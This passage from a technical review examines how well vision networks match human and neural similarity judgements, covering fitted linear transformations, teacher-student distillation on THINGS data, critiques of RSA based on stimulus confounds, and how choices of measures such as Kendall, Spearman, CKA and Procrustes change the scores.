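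A full matrix for 4,096 units has nearly 17 million adjustable values, or about 185 for every comparison in the training data. Attarian and colleagues expected severe overfitting and were surprised not to find it. But their main test held out comparisons rather than pictures, and each of the 208 pictures appears in about 1,600 comparisons. When they held out pictures instead, the models kept the same ranking but were less accurate. Another objection to such flexible fits is that they could make the wrong network look best when networks are compared.

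The best result also required giving up symmetry. In the formula *S*′ = *XWW*ᵀ*X*ᵀ, the similarity of A to B always equals that of B to A. Replacing *WW*ᵀ with an unrestricted matrix removed this constraint and improved predictions. Psychologists have known for decades that people's similarity judgements can be asymmetric. Someone may, for example, find North Korea more like China than China is like North Korea. No arrangement of points can reproduce this, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions. Part of the improvement to 90.3 per cent therefore comes from allowing asymmetry rather than from correcting the network's geometry.

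### The THINGS choices

The THINGS collection goes beyond fruits and birds, with photographs of 1,854 kinds of nameable object, including animals, food, tools and furniture. For the odd-one-out data, researchers took one photograph of each kind and combined them at random into triplets. The set that Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues used contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. These cover less than half a per cent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets, but they are enough to fit a full matrix and test it on objects left out of the fitting.

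Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, using an earlier release of 1.46 million choices. They fitted a separate *W* for each of many networks, using the softmax rule. The noise ceiling was about 67 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

The fitted matrices improved predictions for new objects. They also raised the correlation with two sets of human similarity judgements from other laboratories, collected by having people arrange photographs on a screen. This is stronger evidence than a better score on the original task, because the photographs, people and method were different.

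But the improvement had a limit. Networks trained on very large collections of labelled or captioned images did best, and all of them scored between 60 and 61.5 per cent. A statistical model called VICE, which assigns each object a list of numbers that best explains people's choices and doesn't process images, reached 64 per cent. The gap suggests that the networks lack some of the information or hold it in a form that a linear transformation can't use.

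The numbers in VICE's lists correspond to recognisable properties, such as being an animal or being related to sport. Muttenthaler and colleagues used linear regression to predict these numbers from each network's features. For most networks, the regression explained over 70 per cent of the variance in the properties that mattered most to people's choices, but it did worse on the less important ones. So the claim that networks contain the right information is largely true for the main properties, but less so for the rest.

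### A teacher network and its students

A fitted matrix changes only how researchers compare a network's outputs. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) wanted to change the networks themselves, but even 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 photographs are a narrow basis for retraining a large network. They therefore used the choices to adjust one network, the teacher, and used the teacher to generate training data for others, the students. The method has four steps.

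1. They took SigLIP, a network that had learned to match images to text, and fitted a linear transformation of its features to the THINGS choices. Instead of single answers, they used VICE's estimates of how people would divide among the three options. A penalty kept *W* close to a plain rescaling of all features by the same amount. The teacher's score rose from 44 per cent to 61.7.
2. They applied the teacher to the ImageNet photographs and sorted these into 500 clusters of similar images.
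3. They drew ten million triplets, generally with two images from one cluster and one from another, and used the softmax rule to compute the teacher's probability for each possible odd one out.
4. They trained each student to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from its original settings.

The quantity that training reduces in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum p \,\log\frac{p}{q}$$

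where *p* is the teacher's probability for each of the three options and *q* is the student's. It is zero when the two agree exactly. A student therefore learns that people would find one triplet obvious and another a toss-up, as well as which answer is more likely.

The penalty in step 1 protects fine distinctions. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that fitting *W* to THINGS without such protection scrambled the finer structure of a network's representations. Only 12 per cent of ImageNet test photographs kept the same nearest neighbour, compared with 76 per cent when the fit was designed to preserve local structure. Random triplets mostly test broad distinctions, such as animal against vehicle, so an unprotected fit can match most of the choices without preserving differences between dog breeds.

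The 2025 study collected a new data set, Levels, of odd-one-out choices from 473 people to test the students on broad and fine distinctions separately. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which the networks matched the majority answer, with the range across networks. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Images in the triplet | Networks before | Students after | One person |
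|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| All from one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

The largest gains were for broad comparisons, where the students matched the majority more often than individual people did, which is possible because an individual's answer is noisy. Fine comparisons improved for most networks, but the best score was 62.9 per cent both before and after training. The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad comparisons, the correlation between a network's uncertainty about a triplet and the time people took to answer was about 0.5 after training, up from between −0.01 and 0.18.

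The students also became better at other tasks. When they had to learn new categories from one example each, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests.

### Reweighting or retraining

Not all of these results support the view that only the weights are wrong. Training a student changes the settings in all its layers, so it can acquire features it never had. In a preprint of the same paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) also applied a linear transformation alone to each student, which makes it possible to separate the effect of reweighting existing features from the effect of acquiring new ones. They added a control in which the teacher was the original SigLIP, not adjusted to human choices. The table gives the percentage of THINGS choices predicted.

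| Network | Original training | Unfitted | Linear transformation only | Student of unadjusted teacher | Student of adjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 34.9 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 51.2 | 60.5 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| CapPa | Captioning images | 40.6 | 61.0 | 47.0 | 62.1 |
| SigLIP | Matching images to text | 43.2 | 61.5 | 46.4 | 62.5 |

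For DINOv2, CapPa and SigLIP, the linear transformation alone achieves 85 to 95 per cent of the total gain, so these networks seem to have had most of the relevant information already, but in the wrong proportions. For ViT-B, the transformation achieves only about 40 per cent. The unadjusted teacher can produce about half of ViT-B's gain, so much of the improvement comes from features that SigLIP had learned from a far larger collection of images.

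A linear transformation without the penalty that protects fine distinctions might have helped ViT-B more. The contrast still matters for the debate about shape, because most of the evidence on both sides came from AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet. Like ViT-B, they learned from ImageNet labels, and the case for reweighting is weakest here for networks trained that way.

### From general similarity to shape

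Nearly all of this evidence concerns general similarity, not shape. Peterson and colleagues asked people how similar two pictures were, and in the THINGS task people picked the object that was most different. The instructions for Levels said people could judge images by their meaning or their appearance. Given a snake, a garden hose and a tortoise, someone judging shape would probably pick the tortoise as the odd one out, but someone judging overall similarity might well pick the hose. Fitting a network to general judgements could therefore make its geometry less like human judgements of shape.

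In the 2025 study, for example, ViT-B's representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits before training, because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After training, they were closer to those of other animals. That is an improvement by the standard of general similarity, but not necessarily by that of shape, because lizards have a very different shape from most other animals.

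The algebra and the softmax rule apply unchanged to shape judgements, as does the warning that a low unfitted score doesn't prove that information is missing. The weights and the size of the gains don't carry over. Weights for fruits failed on animals, and weights from THINGS were of little use within a category. In the preprint's tests on Peterson and colleagues' five single-category sets, the linear transformation lowered DINOv2's average correlation with people's ratings from 0.46 to 0.45, but raised it for the mixed set from 0.48 to 0.65. A fixed *W* also gives two objects the same similarity whatever the third one is, so it can't allow for context, a problem that *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses.

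The most direct test on shape is much smaller. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2021) used 60 line drawings of everyday objects from 12 categories. In an earlier experiment, 62 people had rated the visual similarity of all the pairs, and multidimensional scaling had turned the ratings into a four-dimensional map. Directions on this map corresponded to properties such as how elongated an object is and how curved its lines are.

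Bechberger and Kühnberger trained a small convolutional network to classify sketches into 277 categories, then compared its unfitted distances with people's ratings using Kendall's τ. This measure is the number of comparisons between two distances that the network and people put in the same order, minus the number they put in the opposite order, divided by the total number of comparisons. The four-object toy network, which agreed with people on 13 of 15 comparisons, would score 0.73. The sketch network scored about 0.27, which means it agreed with people on roughly 64 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent expected by chance.

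They then fitted a linear map from the network's 512 features to the four coordinates of the human shape map. The linear map explained 52 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of drawings held out of the fitting. This rose to 58 per cent when they trained the network from the start to predict the coordinates and classify sketches at the same time.

For shape too, the unfitted match is a poor guide to how much relevant information a network contains. A version of the network with different training settings had a better unfitted score, 0.33, but its features predicted the shape coordinates less well, at 45 per cent. Another network, trained to reconstruct drawings instead of classifying them, scored 0.30 unfitted and only 26 per cent fitted.

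How much it contains is harder to judge. Bechberger and Kühnberger consider their results not good enough for practical use, and blame the size of the network and the small number of rated drawings. The 52 per cent may also be too high, because they held out individual drawings rather than whole categories. The map could therefore place a new drawing of a bird correctly just by classifying it as a bird and putting it near the others.

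The drawings also showed each object from only one viewpoint. When Fribbles were shown from many angles, VGG-16 matched human judgements barely better than pixels did, even with a fitted distance. A linear transformation can strengthen a feature that records an object's outline, but it can't produce a feature that stays the same as the object turns if no combination of the layer's features does.

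## The case that a high agreement score says little about shared mechanism

RSA measures shared geometry, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that researchers often infer a shared mechanism from it. Two systems share a geometry if they place the same items close together and the same items far apart, and they share a mechanism if they respond to the same features of an image and transform them in similar ways. Dujmović and colleagues question the assumption that a higher score means a network represents shapes more as people do, which researchers tend to accept even when they disagree about how well networks match people on shape.

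Suppose one system records only how glossy an object is, and another records only its global shape. We test them on two glossy light bulbs and two matt toy dogs. Both systems put the bulbs together, the dogs together, and the bulbs far from the dogs. Their dissimilarity matrices are identical, so they correlate at 1, although one system has no information about shape. Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect, in which a confound in the stimuli gives a high agreement score to systems that work differently.

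Now we swap one bulb for a matt one and one dog for a glossy one. The shape system still pairs bulb with bulb, but the gloss system now pairs the glossy bulb with the glossy dog. If each matrix has 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, the correlation over the six pairs drops to −0.5, although neither system has changed. This is a modulation effect, in which the score for the same two systems depends on the stimuli.

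An ordinary confound only has to predict an item's category. A mimic effect requires what Dujmović and colleagues call a second-order confound, which also reproduces the distances between categories. Matching those distances is easy with two categories, which have one distance between them, and much harder with ten, which have 45.

### Birds, bicycles, dogs and airplanes

Their Study 1 demonstrates both effects with systems whose workings are fully known. Each item is a point with two coordinates, which stand for two features of an object. The two systems are defined by kernels, which are formulas that give the similarity of two items after a transformation without carrying out the transformation:

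$$\kappa_1(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\qquad\qquad \kappa_2(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The radial-basis kernel, κ₁, depends only on the straight-line distance between the items, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This kernel corresponds to mapping the items into a space with infinitely many dimensions. The cosine kernel, κ₂, depends only on the angle between the items, measured from the origin. It corresponds to moving every item onto a circle of radius 1.

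The researchers drew 50 items from each of four categories. Birds and bicycles cluster tightly around (1, 8) and (8, 1), while dogs and airplanes cluster more loosely around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The table shows the calculation for a few pairs, with σ set to 5 for illustration.

| Pair | Distance | Radial-basis similarity | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two items in one tight cluster, (1, 8) and (2, 8) | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
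| Centres of birds and bicycles | 9.9 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Two items in the loosest cluster, (10, 6) and (6, 10) | 5.7 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Centres of dogs and airplanes | 9.9 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

For birds and bicycles, both kernels give high similarities within a category and low ones between categories, so the two matrices correlate strongly. The centres of dogs and airplanes are just as far apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin. The cosine kernel therefore gives these two centres the maximum similarity, higher than that of two items from the same loose cluster, and the correlation between the matrices is low.

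Dujmović and colleagues chose the kernels and clusters to produce this result, so the result shows only that the effects are possible. A sceptic could reasonably expect them to disappear with real images, more categories and networks that learn their own features.

### Networks that rely on a single pixel

In Study 2, the researchers trained a VGG-16 network normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as dogs, cats and ships. They measured the distances between the categories in the network's last convolutional layer, then searched for ten positions in the picture frame whose distances followed the same order. If the network placed dogs near cats and far from ships, the dog position had to be near the cat position and far from the ship position. They tried random positions until the correlation between the two sets of distances passed 0.7, then adjusted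 the positions until it passed 0.9.

Next they altered one pixel in every photograph, at the position assigned to the photograph's category, and trained more networks on the altered photographs. These networks could get every label right by finding the pixel. For other networks, the distances between pixel positions were unrelated to the normal network's distances, or ran in the opposite order. The table shows how these networks compared with the normal network.

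| Pixel distances in training | Accuracy with pixel | Accuracy without pixel | RSA score with pixel | RSA score without pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order as the normal network's | Perfect | Near chance | Near the noise ceiling | Low |
| Unrelated | Perfect | Near chance | Much lower | Low |
| Opposite order | Perfect | Near chance | Lowest | Low |

The networks in the top row matched the normal network about as well as another normally trained network would, although they could hardly classify a photograph without the pixel. If these networks had also learned ordinary visual features, and only their final classifier relied on the pixel, the other pixel-trained networks should have scored high too, but they didn't.

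The lower rows also show a limit on the mimic effect. Those networks had a perfect confound, but it wasn't second-order, and RSA didn't give them misleadingly high scores. The researchers also tested on the five most typical photographs from each category, which made a high score easier to reach by removing much of the variation within categories.

### Monkey and human brains

In Study 3, the target was activity in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. The researchers placed a white 5 × 5 pixel patch on each image, because networks struggled to learn from a single pixel with so few examples. They positioned the patches to match the neural distances between categories. The networks that learned from these patches started with random weights, so they couldn't have kept features from earlier training on photographs.

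The patch-trained networks still matched the monkeys' neurons as well as networks trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, gives a *p*-value of 0.38 for the difference. When the researchers compared all 3,200 images individually instead of averaging over categories, the patch-trained networks scored higher than the normal ones.

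The monkeys had viewed the images without patches, so the neurons and the networks responded to slightly different pictures. In both studies, the researchers also copied the confound's distances from the system they wanted to match, and such a close fit would rarely occur by accident.

Study 4 addresses this last objection. Real categories form hierarchies. Dogs and cats are more like each other than like ships, probably in colour and texture as well as shape. A feature that follows the hierarchy might therefore reproduce the distances between categories without anyone arranging it. To test this, the researchers placed the diagnostic pixels in pictures of human and animal faces and bodies, and of natural and artificial objects, using only the hierarchy to choose the positions. In one arrangement, pixels for inanimate things were near the top of the frame and those for animate things near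 the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right.

They then compared the networks with human brain scans, using 92 pictures from an influential experiment by Kriegeskorte and other researchers on people and monkeys. Networks trained on randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower than normal networks, but networks trained on the hierarchical pixels matched the scans about as well as normal networks did (*p* = 0.65 for the difference). This is partly because categories divide a matrix into blocks, so any system that reproduces the blocks gets a good score.

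Dujmović and colleagues conclude that the mistaken inference is "not just possible but also probable". The evidence supports a weaker conclusion because, as they also say, their experiments can't establish whether such confounds are present in existing datasets or explain published scores. The experiment with a hand-placed pixel shows that a feature with the right hierarchy would be enough to produce a high agreement score, but not that texture or colour has that hierarchy in a particular set of photographs.

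The usual remedies for a confound may not help. Researchers can balance a confound across conditions or remove its effect statistically only if they know what it is. Testing on new images doesn't help if the whole collection has the same confound.

None of the four studies used human similarity judgements, but the argument applies to such judgements too, because it requires only two matrices. It also extends beyond RSA. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) makes the same case against Brain-Score, a popular benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict neural activity.

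Some indirect evidence suggests that agreement scores are poor at distinguishing networks that work differently. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that networks differing in many respects reach similar scores when compared with brains. But the scores could also be similar because the networks learn much the same thing. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined over 200,000 dimensions from varied networks and found that some recur across architectures and training tasks, including some that reflect the meaning of an image.

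### Grujičić on measures and mechanisms

The philosopher Bojana Grujičić reaches a similar conclusion without relying on confounds. She disputes the claim, defended in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021), that convolutional networks explain how the brain recognises objects. Both sides accept that a model explains a mechanism if its parts correspond to the parts of the real system that produce the phenomenon, and if the dependencies between the model's parts correspond to real causes. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (Grujičić, 2024) argues that RSA can't establish this correspondence, because each way of measuring dissimilarity picks out a different mechanism.

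Suppose three units respond to an orange with (1, 2, 3), to a pear with (2, 4, 6) and to a lemon with (3, 2, 1). One minus the correlation gives a distance of 0 between orange and pear and 2 between orange and lemon. Straight-line distance gives 3.7 and 2.8, so the lemon is now closer to the orange than the pear is. Correlation ignores the overall strength of the response, so the appropriate measure depends on whether the next stage of processing uses that strength to tell objects apart. Grujičić finds that researchers rarely test this.

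Her example of the consequences is a brain-scanning experiment by Ramírez and colleagues on the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. People viewed faces turned to five different angles. One hypothesis was that each neuron prefers a single view, and another was that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as 45 degrees to the left and to the right. The scans supported the single-view hypothesis when compared by correlation, but didn't distinguish between the two when compared by straight-line distance. These hypotheses come from rival theories of how people recognise a face from different angles, so the choice of measure affected whether the experiment supported one theory over the other.

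This argument is weaker against a network that matches the brain on both measures, since the network would have the relevant property whichever of the two it was. But Grujičić also argues that no measure of geometry can establish what a system represents. She cites evidence that some types of texture-biased network match the geometry of the human inferior temporal cortex about as well as other networks. If objects with similar textures also have similar shapes, a texture-based system and a shape-based one can have the same geometry, which is another example of the mimic effect.

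She suggests finding out which measure is relevant by recording several networks' mistakes on unusual pictures, such as silhouettes and drawings, and checking whether networks with similar geometries make similar mistakes. A measure that rates two networks as nearly identical when their mistakes are quite different is probably tracking something that doesn't matter for recognition. A better test would be to alter the activity directly and observe the effect on recognition.

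Grujičić goes further and argues that current networks don't even show how the brain might recognise objects, because their designs contain so few hypotheses about how the brain represents objects. She contrasts them with an extension of HMAX in which cells tuned to particular views of an object feed into cells that respond to the object from any view. This claim is easier to dispute, because comparing networks can itself test a hypothesis, as when the comparisons between trained and untrained copies tested the effect of recognition training.

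### The reply on behalf of RSA

Most of this criticism does not apply if researchers claim no more than RSA measures. A correlation between two matrices means that two systems arrange the tested items similarly, which is all that Shepard and Chipman's second-order isomorphism requires. Dujmović and colleagues say they object to inferences from RSA, not to RSA itself, and that many researchers use "similar representations" merely as shorthand for similar geometries. The geometry is also worth knowing because it affects which distinctions a later stage of processing can easily use.

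A bolder reply is that the geometry is the representation. Philosophers call this view holism. It holds that an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to other internal states, so two systems with the same relations represent the world in the same way by definition. Paul Churchland defended a version of this view in the 1990s against Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity* recounts Fodor and Lepore's example of one person who represents a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another who represents it as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people don't represent it in the same way.

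Dujmović and colleagues answer that even a holist has to deal with the modulation effect, because two systems may have the same relations among one set of pictures but different relations among another. Holism also does not address the questions most vision scientists want to answer, such as whether a system recognises objects by their shape or by how their surfaces reflect light.

A more practical response is to choose stimuli that separate the rival features. The mixed set of glossy and matt bulbs and dogs separates gloss from shape. A network that scores 0.9 against the shape system on that set can't be using gloss alone, because a network using only gloss would score −0.5. Similarly, the nine unfamiliar objects that Kubilius and colleagues used vary in overall proportions independently of their surface features.

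Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, call for more studies that manipulate images in this way. They had earlier recommended "controversial stimuli", images chosen because models make contrasting predictions about them. Researchers can also build a matrix from an explicit hypothesis, such as that brightness determines the distances, and test whether it fits the data better than rival matrices.

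But each design excludes only the alternatives that someone thought to separate. The nine objects, for example, don't separate local contour from global shape.

### Finding the dimensions behind a score

Researchers can analyse what produced a score instead of designing new stimuli. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) gave VGG-16 the same odd-one-out task as people. They used the 4.7 million THINGS choices as the human data. They computed the network's choices from the layer before its output, for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 kinds of object.

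They then fitted VICE's lists of numbers to both sets of choices. VICE doesn't allow negative numbers and pushes most of them towards zero, so each object has only a few properties and none cancels out another. This makes the dimensions easier to interpret. It found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

The similarity matrices rebuilt from these dimensions correlated at 0.55. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95 per cent of this moderate agreement, so it didn't come from just a few shared dimensions. The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. The network's dimensions included some that seemed to represent roundness, boxiness and tube-like shape.

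Mahner and colleagues found the differences when they examined what the dimensions responded to. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, rated each one as mainly visual, mainly semantic (about what an object is or is for), mixed or unclear. They rated people's dimensions mostly as semantic and the network's mostly as visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, although it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned to match images to text.

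Even dimensions that seemed to correspond differed. The animal dimension from people's choices had consistently high values for animals. The network's version had very low values for some animals and high values for some non-animals, such as cages and mesh. The network's string dimension also included objects that were not string-like, possibly because they were thin and curvy.

People and the network could also make the same choice for different reasons. To detect this, the researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the predicted probability of the choice changed. Suppose the objects are a tiger, a zebra and a plain lorry, and the lorry has zero on both relevant dimensions. For people, let the two animals each have 2 on an "animal" dimension and 0.5 on a "striped" dimension. For the network, let these numbers be the other way round. The softmax rule then gives these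 probabilities for picking the lorry as the odd one out:

| Dimension removed | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| Animal | 39% | 96% |
| Striped | 96% | 39% |

The choices and their probabilities are identical until something is removed. In the real data, Mahner and colleagues found that a sizeable fraction of matching choices depended on very different dimensions. A test that only counts matching choices would count all of these as full agreement.

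People in the THINGS task judged overall similarity, so the finding that people rely more on meaning may not hold for shape. But the method would work equally well on shape judgements, and could show whether a network that picks the same object as people does so because of the object's outline or texture.

Confounds can still mislead this kind of analysis. A dimension gets its label from the photographs that score highest on it, so if round things in the collection are usually shiny, a dimension for shininess may look like one for roundness. Mahner and colleagues checked the network's dimensions by altering the colour, shape or background of objects in photographs, and the values mostly changed as expected from the labels. The same check on people would require them to make new choices about altered pictures.

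VICE needs odd-one-out choices, but the method in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) starts from a similarity matrix. It searches for a small number of non-negative dimensions whose dot products reproduce the matrix and also predict entries left out of the fitting. Researchers could therefore also use it to look for the dimensions behind ratings or brain recordings.

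### What high and low scores allow us to infer

A high score justifies concluding that two systems arrange the tested items similarly, by the measure used. It also counts against any hypothesis that predicts a different arrangement, so how much it supports a shared mechanism depends on which rival explanations it excludes. If reliance on outlines and reliance on texture both predict a score of about 0.9, then observing 0.9 gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

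Very high scores may also justify a conclusion about function, meaning what a system can do with its representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) measures similarity under three families of transformation, including rotations. As similarity approached 1, the probability that two networks had nearly equal accuracy also approached 1. This is compatible with Dujmović and colleagues' results. On photographs that contained the pixel, their pixel-trained networks had the same geometry as a normal network and classified just as well, and the difference in mechanism became visible only on photographs without the pixel.

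A low score can rule out more than a high one. Two systems with identical representations would have identical geometries for every set of stimuli, so if noise can't explain a low score, the representations compared must differ in some way the measure detects. One set of stimuli is enough to show such a difference, but a high score on one set doesn't show that the systems would agree on all the others.

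But two systems can do the same thing and still get a low score, because the weights in later layers can make up for differences in the size of a feature. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. In some types of solution, the similarity matrix can vary widely while the network computes exactly the same function, so RSA scores fluctuate unpredictably. The scores are stable only in solutions that allow only one similarity matrix, and even then two different types of such solution don't match perfectly.

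Training can produce similar discrepancies. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports results from many small networks trained to output two features that differed in difficulty. Ideally, networks that had learned the same pair of features would have scored as the most similar. The scores departed substantially from this pattern because the networks' representations favoured some features over others. So a low score against people's shape judgements doesn't show that a network lacks the features people use.

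## How the choice of comparison measure changes the answer

The same network and the same human answers can produce a high or low similarity score, depending on how the researcher computes it. The researcher has to choose a distance between images inside the network, a statistic for comparing the network's matrix with people's, and whether to compare matrices or score individual answers. Papers often report these choices as one ("we used RSA"), but each can change the result on its own. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) points out that choosing a similarity measure means committing to a view of what matters in the two systems.

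### Distance inside the network

Suppose a layer has two units. A target object produces the activations (1, 1), and two probes produce (1, 0) and (3, 3). The first probe is closer to the target by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, but the second is more similar by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two activation vectors, and (3, 3) points in the same direction as (1, 1).

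| Measure | Target and (1, 0) | Target and (3, 3) | Nearer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1 | 2.83 | (1, 0) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 1 | (3, 3) |

The probe at (3, 3) has the target's pattern of activation at three times the strength. Cosine ignores this difference, which is appropriate if strength reflects the picture's contrast rather than its shape. But if the units respond to spikes, a tripled response may mean that the shape has many more spikes, and cosine leaves out that real difference.

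When every list has length 1, the two measures put all pairs in the same order, because

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

where *θ* is the angle between *x* and *y*. So the choice comes down to whether to throw the lengths away. One minus the correlation, the distance that Kubilius and colleagues used, throws away slightly more. It subtracts each list's own average before taking the cosine, so it also ignores a constant added to every unit.

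### Rotating and stretching the axes

A rotation multiplies each list by a matrix *Q* for which *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity matrix. The squared distance between two rotated points is therefore

$$\lVert Qx-Qy\rVert^2 = (x-y)^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,(x-y) = \lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

which proves that rotation leaves Euclidean distances intact. The same cancellation preserves dot products and cosines. It doesn't preserve the correlation between two lists, because a rotation changes each list's average.

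By contrast, stretching the second unit's activations by a factor *s* changes the squared distance between two points to Δ₁² + *s*²Δ₂², where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are their original differences on the two units. Pairs that differ on the second unit move apart, while the distances between other pairs stay the same. In the toy network with objects A, B, C and D, tripling the second unit's activations moves D from (4, 2) to (4, 6). The Spearman correlation with people's ratings drops from 0.89 to 0.37, although the layer has lost no information.

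*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) explains that a measure unaffected by both rotation and the scale of each feature is unaffected by every invertible linear change. This is because any such change consists of a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (allowing for reflections). A measure that is unaffected by rotation must therefore either count the relative sizes of the features as part of the representation or give a network full credit for any geometry that a fitted invertible linear transformation could produce.

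### Statistics for comparing two systems

Pearson's correlation compares the dissimilarities themselves. For the network's values *a* and people's values *b*, with averages *ā* and *b̄*, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(b-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2\,\sum (b-\bar b)^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation, *r*, stays the same when a constant is added to every dissimilarity or when they are all doubled, but a nonlinear change, such as squaring them, usually changes it. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks. Kendall's depends on how often two dissimilarities come in the same order for the network as for people. Neither changes as long as the dissimilarities stay in the same order.

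| Statistic | Toy network | Toy network with distances squared |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Spearman | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Kendall | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Kendall's rank correlation is usually lower than Spearman's for the same data, so the Kendall correlation of 0.27 that Bechberger and Kühnberger reported for their sketch network isn't comparable with a Spearman correlation of 0.27. The two measures can also disagree about which network is better. Suppose two networks each rank six pairs of shapes by similarity. One matches the human ranking except for three separate swaps of neighbouring pairs, and the other puts a single pair three places out of position. Each network gets 3 of the 15 comparisons between pairs wrong, so both score 0.6 by Kendall. Spearman's formula squares the differences in rank, so it gives the first network 0.83 and the second 0.66.

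Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the activations. Let *X* and *Y* hold one row per image for each system. The method computes the dot products of all pairs of images, *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ, and centres both matrices so that every row and column averages zero. The score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

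where the tildes mark the centred matrices. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets this as the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices. It runs from 0 to 1.

Alex Williams points out in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that CKA and RSA become equivalent once RSA includes a centring step, though researchers routinely treat them as separate tools. The squared distance between images *i* and *j* is *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ. Centring removes *K*ᵢᵢ, which is constant along a row, and *K*ⱼⱼ, which is constant down a column. This leaves −2 times the centred *K*, and the factor of −2 cancels when both systems have it. So if a study finds agreement by CKA but not by RSA, the cause must be a detail such as the choice of distance, the centring or the use of ranks.

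CKA can overstate the similarity between two representations when features far outnumber stimuli, which is a risk in experiments with few pictures. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) deals with this bias. Suppose an experiment uses 50 pictures and compares two layers of 4,096 units that output only unrelated random noise. Each picture's dot product with itself is far larger than its dot products with the others, so both layers' dot-product matrices have large values on the diagonal and much smaller ones elsewhere, and CKA comes out at about 0.99. A corrected version of CKA removes the diagonal's contribution. Ordinary RSA avoids this problem because it leaves the diagonal out.

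Procrustes distance lays one arrangement of points over the other and measures what still doesn't fit. It shifts both arrangements to the origin, scales them to the same overall size, and finds the rotation or reflection *T* that brings them closest:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{T}\,\lVert X - YT\rVert$$

Here *X* and *Y* have already been shifted and scaled, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Procrustes distance and CKA ignore the same changes (shifting, rotating, reflecting and uniform scaling), but they weight features differently. The dot products in CKA square the strength of each feature, which lets the strongest one dominate. Suppose one layer records objects' proportions and, independently and half as strongly, their spikiness, while another records only the proportions. CKA between them is 0.97, even though spikiness is lost entirely. One minus the Procrustes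 distance is 0.54, on a scale that runs from −0.41 to 1.

People who rate pairs of shapes don't provide activations, so neither method applies directly to their ratings. Multidimensional scaling can turn the ratings into coordinates, but the score then also depends on how well the coordinates fit the ratings. Rank correlation works on the ratings without converting them to coordinates.

### Nineteen networks and their classifications

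All these measures are mathematically reasonable, so choosing among them requires an outside standard. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), Bo, Soni and colleagues proposed the standard that networks with similar representations should also behave similarly. They compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets. Some datasets contained altered images of the ImageNet categories, such as silhouettes, and others were for new tasks, such as classifying flowers.

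For each pair of networks, researchers computed the similarity of the representations by several measures. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and compared which new images the classifiers got right, which categories they confused and how they spread their confidence. Finally, they correlated the similarity of the representations with the similarity of the classifiers' answers across pairs of networks.

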